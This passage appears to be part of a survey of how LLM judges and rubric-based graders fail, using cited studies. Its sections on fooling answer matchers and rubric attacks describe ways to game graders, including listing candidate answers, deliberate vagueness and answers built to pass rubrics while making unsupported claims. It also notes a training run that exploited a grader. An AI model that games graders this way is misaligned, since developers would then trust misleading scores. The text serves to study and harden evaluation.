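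Instructions matter too, though they don't account for the whole difference. The physics prompt told judges to compare the response with the solution and to be strict, but also to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct. The SimpleQA prompt has no instruction for a reference that looks wrong. When Lee and colleagues added an order to use only the reference, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ fell to 34.1 points, which is still large. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, found that a short "strict grader" preamble was enough to make the marks of 14 out of 17 open models badly inaccurate on a computer vision exam. But the physics judges were also told to be strict, and they marked better with the correct solution than without a solution, so strictness can't be the main reason for their errors with false solutions.

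Whether a judge should follow a reference it disagrees with depends on the reason for the disagreement. The judge should follow the reference if the benchmark contains deliberately altered facts or facts newer than the judge's training data, but overrule it if the reference has a misprint. The judge may be unable to distinguish these cases, because in both the reference contradicts what it learned in training.

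Human labels don't always show whether a grader's verdict is right. The annotation guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) tell people to count an answer as correct if it means the same as one of the references, so agreement with those people can't expose a bad reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error, on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference assumed that the question was about the cast of the 2003 film, but the response was about the characters, and the judge accepted it from its own knowledge. The paper acknowledges that the response answered a much more obvious reading of the question, so the one recorded error was arguably a good decision.

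### When the reference leaves out correct answers

Even a correct reference may cause judges to reject correct answers. When the five judges in the physics study had correct solutions, the number of wrong answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. The increase is too small to prove much, but a solution might help a judge spot a wrong number while also making it accept a narrower range of answers as correct.

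Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested reference-based grading on short factual questions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. People labeled the answers by whether they were factually correct, not by whether they matched the reference. Among 624 answers, a judge that saw only the references accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones. Most of the wrongful rejections occurred where the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. Such errors can reverse a ranking if one system gives correct answers that are missing from the references more often than another does.

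Some references are out of date. For "What is the largest city in Ohio?" the dataset lists Cleveland, but Columbus has since overtaken it. The judge, a reasoning model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave "Columbus" a score of 0. It was prompted to use only the supplied evidence, so it may have rejected an answer it would have given on its own.

To reduce such errors, Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm, which supplements the references with facts from Wikipedia:

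1. A language model writes search queries from the question alone, and a second call condenses the retrieved passages into a short note. Neither call sees the answer, so the answer can't influence the evidence.
2. The judge checks whether the answer commits to one candidate and whether it matches a reference.
3. If it doesn't match, the judge checks the note. If the note doesn't settle the matter and the answer is simply different from the references, the judge uses its own knowledge.
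4. The judge also looks for false statements about the thing asked and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. A program turns all of this into a score from 0 to 1.

The development data included 26 answers that were labeled incorrect in the dataset but that the annotators judged correct. Average scores for these answers were between 0.29 and 0.34 from judges with only the references, and between 0.65 and 0.78 from judges with retrieved facts.

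The researchers then fixed the design and tested it on 998 new answers, of which people labeled 400. About 30% of the answers that the dataset marked incorrect were factually correct. The table compares FactForm with a reference-only judge that gives a yes or no.

| Grader | Average score lost by correct answers | Average score given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.198 | 0.027 |
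| FactForm without the note | 0.115 | about the same as FactForm |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

Most of the gain for correct answers came from letting the judge use its own knowledge when an answer matched no reference. The version that did this without a retrieved note removed more than two thirds of the difference between the other two graders. Adding the note helped further, but it could also mislead the judge. One note described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, and FactForm accepted "9" when the right answer was 8.

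FactForm's extra leniency is a disadvantage when the references are good. On answers that the dataset marked as correct, its average error was 0.244, compared with 0.192 for the reference-only judge. FactForm's benefit also depended on the judge model. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, FactForm's error was no lower than that of the reference-only judges on the answers that all of them scored.

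A judge's own answer can also act as a bad reference. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge first answers the question, then grades other answers using its own as the reference. This made it much better at catching wrong answers when its own answer was right, but when its own answer was wrong, it graded worse and could penalize correct ones. A holistic judge that works out an answer before grading runs the same risk, even without a supplied reference.

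### Scores attached to references, and earlier grades

Some prompts tell the judge what score the reference deserves. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with five judges on 4,781 responses that people had scored from 1 to 5. The original references deserved a 5. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to produce weaker references deserving 1 to 4, with one model writing them and the other checking their quality.

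Adding the top-scoring reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. *JudgeLM* (2023) had already reported that GPT-4 scored most samples differently when it had a reference. The changes from adding the top-scoring reference, worth a 5, were often improvements, because agreement with people was consistently at or near its best with it. With a reference worth 1 to 4, three of the judges tended to give the response a similar score to the reference's. It isn't clear that the number itself caused this, because a reference labeled 2 was also a worse piece of writing than one labeled 5. Attaching a 2 to an excellent reference would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text.

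Marked examples can make a grader look much better than it is. Yeadon and colleagues also had their judges mark 55 scripts of short physics essays. Without help, the judges gave an average of about 52 out of 100, while human markers gave 66. The researchers then showed the judges examples at five levels, with their human marks. The error of the judges' combined mark fell from 13.4 points to 3.2, less than half the average difference between two human markers. But the rank correlation between the combined marks and the human average was only 0.03. The judges had learned roughly what marks people give, and a program that gave every script a 66 might have done about as well. The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, with an average correlation of 0.05, so we can't tell from these essays whether the judges could recognize a good one.

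A judge may also see an earlier grade for the same answer, for example when a system revises and resubmits its work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts using a 0–5 scale. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the passing mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

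Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores as a result. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and their pass rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. The effect was close to zero for two of the Llama models.

The size of the earlier score sometimes made almost no difference. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score, with almost no variation between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. The judge may simply have treated the text as one that had failed before. The prompts with an earlier score also included an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

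Wrong labels had a similar effect on real work. The researchers took 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which sorts them into three classes, and had GPT-4.1 classify them again. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the system's mistakes when it didn't see the original label, and 11.3% when it did. On messages that the system had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning to disregard the history removed that drop on average, but when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, the same warning hardly changed the effect of the earlier score.

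## Experiments with hedged answers and lists of candidate answers

Even a correct and complete reference does not settle how to grade a response that names more than one answer. A model that answers "Canberra or Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia has named the right city without showing that it knows which one is the capital. Graders vary widely in how they score such responses, and did so long before LLM judges.

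### How string rules score a list

Older question-answering tests mostly used two scores, exact match and token F1. Exact match gives credit only if the response and the reference are the same string, so any list fails. Token F1 measures word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that match the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. If the reference is "Canberra", the response "Canberra or Sydney" contains the whole reference, but only one of its three words matches, so it scores 0.5. A third rule, containment, only checks whether the reference appears somewhere in the response, so it gives full credit to any list that includes the right answer.

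Word overlap penalizes lists, but not enough to deter an unsure examinee from listing. If every candidate is a single word, a list of $k$ candidates that includes the right answer scores $2/(k+1)$. If it scored only $1/k$, listing could never beat the best single guess. With ten equally likely candidates, naming one earns 0.1 on average, while naming all ten earns 2/11, or about 0.18.

Exact match is safer against lists than word overlap or containment, but it rejects far too many correct answers. Feng and colleagues compared the three rules on 384 answers that people had checked for factual correctness. On average, correct answers lost 82% of their credit under exact match, 67% under word overlap and 28% under containment, while wrong answers received 1%, 7% and 6% of full credit, respectively. These were ordinary answers, so the 6% for containment doesn't show how much credit it would give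 to deliberate lists.

Some researchers limit the length of the response instead. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses containment but limits the response to five times the length of the reference or the reference plus fifteen tokens (words or pieces of words), whichever is larger. This stops a model from getting credit by copying a whole passage. But a one-word reference still allows a response of sixteen tokens, which is enough for a list such as "Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth".

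### SimpleQA's rule and its variants

An LLM judge can follow a rule that grades a response by what it commits to. In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues define a response as correct if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it. A response is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge, and "not attempted" if it neither contradicts the reference nor fully contains it.

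This rule distinguishes doubt about one answer from a choice among several. One of the prompt's examples of a correct response names Barack Obama's two daughters and adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to double-check. But when the reference is the Dutch footballer Wout Weghorst, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" and a response that names Weghorst but adds, with explicit doubt, that van Dijk scored too are both incorrect.

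*SimpleQA Verified* changed the rule for grading hedged answers and lists of candidates. To find unclear cases, its developers had the original grader mark each response ten times with increased randomness, then read the responses whose grades disagreed most. Soft refusals and hedges often recurred among them. Under the revised rule, a response may discuss several candidates if it finally commits to the right one, and a list without a commitment counts as not attempted. The stated aim is to keep models from benefiting by listing guesses.

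The new label actually makes listing cheaper. SimpleQA's overall score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

where $c$, $i$ and $n$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 40 wrong, and answers another 20 with uncommitted lists. The original rule counts the lists as incorrect and gives a score of 0.40. The revised rule gives 0.44, exactly what the model would have got by answering "I don't know" 20 times.

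Neither version discourages single guesses. Under the formula, guessing raises the expected score more than abstaining does whenever the guess's chance of being right exceeds half the score the model would otherwise have. A model with a score of 0.4 therefore gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always helps when that chance is above 50%, and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, guessing helps only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

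Graders in 2026 papers follow different rules for hedged answers and lists of candidate answers. *AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, still uses SimpleQA's original wording. The judge in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) must reject a response that gives several possible answers without choosing one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) quotes the rule used by xVerify, a small grading model, which is to grade the final answer when a response gives several. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has the loosest rule. Its grader must ignore linguistic cues and accept any response that "matches, implies or covers" the right answer.

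The table applies some of these rules by hand to three responses about Australia.

| Rule | "Canberra or Sydney" | "Probably Canberra, but I'm not sure" | "Canberra or Sydney, most likely Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Containment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SimpleQA | incorrect | correct | unclear |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | not attempted | correct | correct |
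| *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* | incorrect | correct | correct |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | probably correct | correct | correct |

Word overlap gets the order backwards, because the extra words of an honest "I'm not sure" cost more than a rival answer does.

### Doubt about a single answer

LLM judges can also penalize hedging too heavily. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test with 2,000 short answers that people had already graded for correctness. GPT-4o added phrases expressing doubt or confidence to the answers without changing the facts, and LLM judges graded each version against the reference.

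On one set of correct answers, Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of the originals but only 48% of the versions with doubt added, while Llama-3-70B dropped only from 95% to 92%. Adding doubt also made the judges accept fewer wrong answers. The smaller judge's rate fell from 53% to 13%, and the larger one's from 32% to 24%. Human judges graded the content and ignored the phrasing. Both models are old, and the effect was smaller in the larger one, so it may be slight in current judges. Still, a benchmark of factual reliability could perversely score a model that admits uncertainty below an equally accurate one that doesn't.

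### Trying to fool an answer matcher

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reported that LLM matchers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but left open whether vague or multiple answers could fool them. Khatore and colleagues studied this using answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B to 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

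Both are multiple-choice tests, so the researchers removed questions containing phrases that make no sense without the options, such as "which of the following". This filter is fairly loose. In the earlier study, human annotators found only 126 GPQA Diamond questions specific enough to have a unique answer without the options.

Each examinee answered every question in four ways:

- **Ordinary.** Three or four concise sentences.
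- **Padded.** Ten to fifteen sentences.
- **Several answers when unsure.** Three or four vague but confident sentences. The prompt suggested including several answers if the examinee was unsure, and put fooling the grader ahead of accuracy.
- **Contradiction.** The examinee saw the options and wrote an answer with the most correct one near the start and the most incorrect one near the end, presented as equally valid.

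Four matchers graded the responses: GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B, the smallest. Each gave both a yes/no verdict and a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The prompts included instructions to be strict and to compare the response with the reference, but no rule for grading multiple answers.

None of the tactics worked well. Khatore and colleagues report that manipulated responses got lower average scores than ordinary ones in every experiment except those with Gemma on GPQA.

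The paper gives detailed results for the several-answers tactic on GPQA. The table shows the range of success rates across four groups of responses (two examinees, each answering quantitative and qualitative questions) and how many groups had a higher average score than with ordinary answers.

| Matcher | Success, yes/no | Success, 0 to 1 | Average rose, yes/no | Average rose, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
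| GPT-4.1 mini | 1–4% | 33–49% | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4–7% | 21–35% | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3–9% | 17–48% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0–8% | 13–28% | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

These results are less uniform than the paper's summary implies. On the 0-to-1 scale, the average score rose in seven of the eight groups with Qwen2.5-7B as the examinee, and in none with GPT-4.1 mini. The rises were small, at most 0.3 standard deviations across both kinds of scoring, and with about 100 questions per group, many could be due to chance. But the pattern makes sense if Qwen was wrong more often to begin with, since being vague loses fewer points when the first guess is poor.

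### Why the success rates differ so much

Under yes/no scoring, the tactic succeeds when the matcher rejects the ordinary answer and accepts the manipulated one. With scores from 0 to 1, it succeeds whenever the manipulated answer scores higher, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as much as a rise from 0 to 1. Decreases don't lower the success rate, so a tactic that raised a third of the scores by 0.1, lowered another third by 0.1 and left the rest unchanged would have a success rate of 33% and an average gain of zero.

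Even a second ordinary answer to the same question would sometimes outscore the first, and Khatore and colleagues don't report how often. The 49% therefore mostly measures how many scores rose by any amount. GPT-4.1 mini has the highest success rate on the fine scale and one of the lowest under yes/no scoring, which suggests many of the increases were small.

The yes/no rates, by contrast, understate how often the tactic works, because they are shares of all questions, including those where the matcher had already accepted the ordinary answer and the tactic couldn't succeed. If a matcher accepted half of the ordinary answers, a 5% success rate would mean that the tactic worked on one in ten of the questions whose ordinary answers were rejected.

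This also explains how Gemma could have a success rate of 0% in one group without being a good grader. Manipulation can barely raise the scores of a grader that already accepts nearly every response. On GPQA, Gemma gave far higher scores than the other matchers, and it accepted every response on some subsets.

Partial credit has mixed effects on ordinary answers. In the test by Feng and colleagues, a reference-only judge that scored from 0 to 1 gave wrong answers more credit on average than the yes/no judge did (0.062 against 0.027). But it deducted less from correct answers (0.169 against 0.198) and was slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Partial credit for lists is riskier. FactForm, for example, gives a response with several candidates a base score of 0.25. This does little harm when the grader is only used to evaluate finished answers. If the grader supplied the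 reward in training, though, a model could gain by listing candidates whenever its best guess had less than about a 25% chance of being correct.

### When the right answer is certainly in the list

The results of Khatore and colleagues are good evidence that a simple instruction to be vague doesn't fool these matchers. They are much weaker evidence about listing candidate answers, because many of the manipulated responses may not have contained the right answer.

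In the paper's own example, the question asks how the spectrum of a lithium ion compares with that of hydrogen. The ordinary answer correctly states that the wavelengths are one-ninth as long. The manipulated answer says only that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number". It never gives the factor of nine, and it doesn't list any candidates. Since the correct answer is missing, rejecting this response doesn't test whether a matcher would wrongly accept a response because it contains the correct answer.

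The contradiction tactic comes closer, but the examinee still had to pick the "most correct" option itself. If it picked wrongly, both halves of the response were wrong. A rejection could mean that the matcher noticed the contradiction or that the examinee didn't know the answer, and the averages don't distinguish the two. The examinee also wrote each manipulated response from scratch, so some "successes" may have occurred because it did better the second time.

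A cleaner test would include the reference answer in every response alongside one, two or ten competing answers, and vary whether the response ends by committing to one of them. There seems to be no published test of this kind on current LLM matchers. In the medical exam, GPT-4 almost never accepted the mixed answers, even though each contained a correct diagnosis, but it had no reference answer to match them against.

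The tactics were also prompts that stayed the same for every question, and Khatore and colleagues list adaptive attacks as future work. A model in training can learn whatever wording a particular grader accepts, and at least one training run has exploited a SimpleQA-style grader.

### Questions with several right answers

Some questions ask for a list, such as which countries meet certain conditions. These questions require several answers, and the grader has to decide how to handle wrong or missing items.

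*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests web-search agents on 900 questions, many of which have a set of answers. An LLM judge checks each item in the response against the reference set. The main score is F1, which again combines precision and recall, here calculated over list items. On questions with only one answer, a hedged answer such as "Canberra or Sydney" fails outright.

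*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a very different rule for list questions. A response is correct if every item in it belongs to the reference set, even if it gives only one, and a single wrong item makes it incorrect. The judge matched human labels on 99.3% of these questions, which confirms that it applied the rule accurately but not that the rule suits every purpose. For a question with five right answers, the rules compare as follows:

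| Response | Recall only | F1 | Every item must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right item | 0.20 | 0.33 | correct |
| All five right items | 1.00 | 1.00 | correct |
| Five right and five wrong items | 1.00 | 0.67 | incorrect |

With recall alone, extra items cost nothing and the best strategy is to list everything. The strict rule makes it safest to give the one item the model is surest of. F1 lies between them, but it too can reward guesses. If a response has $m$ right items out of $s$ listed and the reference has $r$, then $F_1 = 2m/(s+r)$. Adding an item that is right with probability $p$ raises the expected score when

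$$\frac{2(m+p)}{s+r+1} > \frac{2m}{s+r}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

An agent with an F1 of 0.8 raises its score only by adding items that are more than 40% likely to be right. For an agent with an F1 of 0.4, the threshold is 20%, so a weak agent can add more guesses than a strong one without lowering its score.

In tests by Gupta and colleagues, between 2% and 12% of agents' responses contained every right answer plus at least one wrong one. The weakest agents had the lowest rates, but only because they seldom found all the right answers. Among responses that did contain every right answer, between 10% and 21% also included wrong ones, and the weakest agents did not clearly do better. Gupta and colleagues call this hedging, though an agent that lists Pluto as a planet may simply believe it is one.

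Even a score that penalizes wrong items can give undeserved credit if one right item counts more than once. A response that lists "United States", "USA" and "America" has named one country, but a judge that checks each item separately could mark all three as right. To prevent this, the graders in *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) match listed items one-to-one with items in the reference set, which leaves two of the three names unmatched.

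## Answers written to pass a rubric without being good

A fixed tactic, such as copying words or being vague, is the same for every question. A harder test is to show a capable model the rubric and let it choose its own tactic. Most experiments of this kind follow the same four steps:

1. Someone, usually a language model, writes a rubric for a question.
2. An attacker, normally another model, reads the rubric and writes an answer that should score highly despite being bad.
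3. A judge scores the answer against the rubric.
4. A checker, either a model or a person, decides independently whether the answer really is bad.

For the three-criterion rubric about ice, an attacker might write: "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because water expands as it freezes and its molecules form an open lattice. This is why ice floats on warm lakes and sinks in cold ones." The answer meets every criterion and earns 10 out of 10, although its last sentence is false.

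The independent check matters most because a high score doesn't prove that the attack worked. The attacker may have earned it by writing a good answer. In *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), three people reviewed 25 of the attacker's high-scoring answers, and the majority judged six of them to be good.

A bad answer can pass a rubric for several reasons. The judge may misread a criterion and credit the answer for something it doesn't do. A criterion may reward the wrong thing, so a judge who applies it correctly still prefers the worse answer. Or the rubric may have no criterion that covers the fault, as in the sinking ice example.

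### Questions that the evidence can't settle

The most detailed study of criteria that reward the wrong thing is *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026). It introduces 169 tasks, each with a few documents and a question that calls for a conclusion the documents don't support. An honest answer has to explain why they don't support it, for example because there is too little evidence or because the sources contradict each other.

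Each task comes with an honest reference answer and a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must say and what it must not claim. The model that writes the rubric sees neither. Its prompt asks for a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 100 using only the documents, and gives no hint that the question is unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 then attacks the rubric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores both the attack and the honest answer. Finally, Opus 5 serves as the checker and compares the attack with the certificate. A rubric counts as exploited if

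$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad\text{and}\quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate,}$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, $a^*$ the attack and $a_0$ the honest answer. A harsh rubric that gives both answers low scores is therefore not exploited, provided that the honest one still comes first.

One task asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage without hedging. The documents are excerpts from a 2022 review. They report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, and they contain no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model wrote this rubric:

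| What earns full credit | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives one percentage with one decimal place | 15 |
| Doesn't hedge or express uncertainty | 15 |
| For preventing infection, gives 0.0% because there are no trials | 20 |
| For hospital patients, gives 0.0% or about 50.0%, citing the very uncertain evidence | 20 |
| Uses the definition of "very low certainty" to justify the number | 15 |
| Gives a number consistent with these points and explains it | 10 |
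| Uses only the supplied documents | 5 |

The attacker's answer of "0.0%" scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents don't allow an estimate, scored 36. The rubric treats a lack of trials as proof that the drug doesn't work, when it only means that nobody has tested whether it does. The honest answer's low score comes mainly from the rubric rather than the judge, because under the rubric's notes a refusal gets none of the 30 points for an unhedged percentage and at most partial credit on the next 55.

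Eleven models wrote rubrics for the same 150 tasks. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini, with the open model DeepSeek V4-Flash at 17%. Rubrics from the strongest models were generally exploited less often than those from the small ones, but differences between models of similar rank aren't statistically reliable.

The type of task mattered more than the model. For three Claude models, the attacker exploited 52% to 60% of rubrics on tasks with insufficient evidence and 16% to 24% on tasks with conflicting sources. The rate was at most 16% on the other types and zero on questions with a false premise. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

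Qin and colleagues also selected 45 hard tasks, on which at least two of three reference models had written exploitable rubrics. Exploitation rates there ran from 36% to 98%. That says little about how common the problem is, since the researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty, but it allows a comparison with two rubrics that no model generated:

- A rubric made from each task's certificate was never exploited. This is partly circular, because the checker uses the same certificate.
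- A deliberately crude rubric, identical for all tasks, rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging. The attacker exploited it on 64% of tasks.

Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did no better than the crude one. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a task-specific criterion, such as "state the threshold", which unsupported claim to make. In a later run with another attacker, one attack was just "3" and another just "Yes". Each scored 100, while the honest answer scored 10. But the other four models, Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models, wrote rubrics that did better than the crude one, at 36% to 51%, so specific criteria don't necessarily make a rubric worse.

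A model often writes both a sound rubric and a faulty one for the same question. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, the attacker exploited some but not all of them on 27 tasks. Asking for a rubric that rewards faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for three models, but only to between 22% and 49%.

### What happens when only the checker changes

These attackers nearly always satisfy the judge, so the measured rate depends almost entirely on the checker. Across 2,100 attacks, the checker found violations in 522 answers, and only eight of those 522 scored below the honest answer.

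To see how much this matters, Qin and colleagues took Opus 5's rubrics for the 45 hard tasks, attacks written by GPT-5.5 and the judge's scores, and changed only the checker:

| Checker | Rubrics counted as exploited | Honest reference answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (67%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 of 45 (76%) | 3 |

The headline rates of 8% to 26% all come from Opus 5, the most lenient of the three checkers. The rates could be considerably higher under another checker, but we can't just double them, because this test used one model's rubrics on an unusually hard set of tasks. We also don't know whether the eleven models would stay in the same order.

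It isn't clear which checker is right. In an earlier test, one of the researchers labeled 40 answers without seeing Opus's verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts on 38. This gives Opus some support, but nobody labeled the 45 attacks in the checker comparison.

Part of the disagreement may come from the certificate, which is much like a rubric whose items must all pass. An answer violates it by making an unsupported claim or by omitting one required caution. The three honest answers that GPT-5.6-sol rejected did depart from their certificates. For example, one omitted required cautions about a small study, and another attributed a figure to the wrong organization. A checker that enforces every item this literally could also count some attacks as violations because they are incomplete, even if they claim nothing false.

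The other two checkers also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, so these are the most reliable part of the count, though an error in a certificate could still mislead all three. The percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The ivermectin case is strong evidence that the problem exists, because a reader can see what is wrong with the rubric without relying on the checkers or certificates.

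### Answers that mislead the judge

Changing the judge had much less effect than changing the checker. Qin and colleagues had three Claude models judge the same 60 attacks, and the choice of judge never changed whether a rubric counted as exploited. This suggests that the fault was mostly in the rubrics, though the test was limited because only ten of the attacks violated the certificate.

Judges probably play a larger part in the results of Roy and colleagues, who work at Amazon. They tested reusable rubrics, whose criteria apply to many different prompts. The attacker, Kimi K2 Thinking, wrote 500 attacks on each criterion. DeepSeek-V3 scored each attack from 0 to 10, and Mistral Large 3 decided whether it violated the purpose of the criterion, without seeing the score. For one criterion, the "Verified Fool Rate" is

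$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[J_i \ge 7]\,V_i$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks, $J_i$ is the judge's score for attack $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 if the checker finds a violation and 0 if not. A good answer with a high score doesn't count, and neither does a bad answer that the judge caught.

Average rates for six methods of producing rubrics ranged from 30% to 52%. These are shares of attacks on single criteria, so they aren't comparable with the headline rates in *ImpossibleRubrics*, which are shares of whole rubrics.

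One criterion requires a response to derive all its claims from reported evidence or established mechanisms. The attacker's best approach is to surround unsupported claims with citations and technical vocabulary. A judge that accepts this has misread the criterion and is committing a more sophisticated form of keyword crediting.

Like Qin and colleagues, Roy and colleagues argue that specific criteria are easier to exploit because they give the attacker a precise target. Their results only partly fit this claim. Auto-Rubric had the lowest rate, 30%, and its criteria may have been hard to target because they applied to only about 3% of prompts in one dataset. But Inverse CAI, which reduces human preferences to a handful of very general principles, had the highest rate, 52%.

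Agreement between judges was also an unreliable guide. Judges agreed least when they used Auto-Rubric's criteria, which had the lowest fool rate, and agreed fairly well when they used Inverse CAI's, which had the highest. Judges can agree because the same trick fools all of them.

Roy and colleagues compared the checker with the majority verdict of three people on 42 high-scoring answers, 25 of them attacks and 17 ordinary responses. The people called 19 of the answers exploitative. The checker flagged 22, including 16 of those 19, so the published rates may be somewhat too high. Editing the criteria in response to successful attacks lowered the rate for one group of rubrics from 46% to 36%.

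### Faults that no criterion covers

A rubric can also fail because its author thought about the question from only one point of view. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics from a single all-purpose prompt with rubrics that pool criteria from five roles: a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist.

A small Qwen model wrote both kinds of rubric for 400 questions. For each rubric, GPT-4o had to write an answer that met every criterion but was poor in any respect the criteria left out, for instance by including subtly wrong facts or omitting safety warnings. GPT-4o then rated the overall quality of the answers from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubrics. A high rating means that the rubric left GPT-4o little room to write a bad answer. Fu and colleagues present the results as evidence that single-viewpoint rubrics are easier to exploit.

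The experiment's design weakens this evidence. GPT-4o was both the attacker and the checker, and no step confirmed that each answer passed its rubric. Pooling five roles also produces more criteria, which would make it harder for bad answers to pass even if the roles made no difference. Fu and colleagues controlled for this in a separate test of how well the rubrics separated correct answers from wrong ones. Pooling five rubrics from the all-purpose prompt gave accuracies of 43.9% and 45.1% on two benchmarks, compared with 51.2% and 55.1% for the five roles. Varying the roles therefore seems to help beyond adding more criteria, at least with ordinary answers.

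One of their examples is a request for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The single-viewpoint rubric gives 9 of its 19 points for covering all the companies, while the pooled rubric rewards an answer that calls the request impractical and proposes a method instead. The answer shown as passing the single-viewpoint rubric is a brief overview that begins with Apple and Amazon. The NASDAQ lists thousands of companies, so a judge that gives this overview full marks has probably misapplied the criteria, in addition to any fault in the rubric.

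In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu tested rubrics' coverage by damaging answers without looking at the criteria. They took answers that the grader had already scored on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, then reversed the meaning of statements, deleted parts or added irrelevant text. Reversing statements lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench (a steeper slope means that the score falls faster as more sentences change). Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. This fits Ryu and colleagues' argument that rubric scores usually measure recall and not precision.

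Reversing sentences is crude, however, and realistic errors are harder to catch. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert a single medical error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, into each otherwise unchanged answer. The model didn't see the rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and in about 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

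On all three medical benchmarks that Farrow and colleagues tested, the most common result was that both versions got the same score. They summarize the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher plus half the share of ties, so a rubric that can't tell the versions apart gets 0.5. HealthBench did best with 0.599. If $W$, $T$ and $L$ are the shares of wins, ties and losses for the original, then

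$$W - L = 2\left(W + \tfrac{T}{2}\right) - 1 = 2 \times 0.599 - 1 \approx 0.20,$$

so the original beat the damaged version only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost to it.

Gaps in the rubrics' coverage seem to be the main cause. When Farrow and colleagues regraded part of the HealthBench data with two other judges, ties remained the most common result. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds, which a rubric's author can hardly list in advance, were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although clinicians agreed they were serious.

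Criteria written for a particular question distinguished the two versions better than generic ones did (0.61 against 0.54). Specific criteria may help an attacker, but they also help catch ordinary mistakes. If a developer responds to attacks by making every criterion vaguer, the rubric could miss more of those mistakes.

### Attackers that can read the rubric

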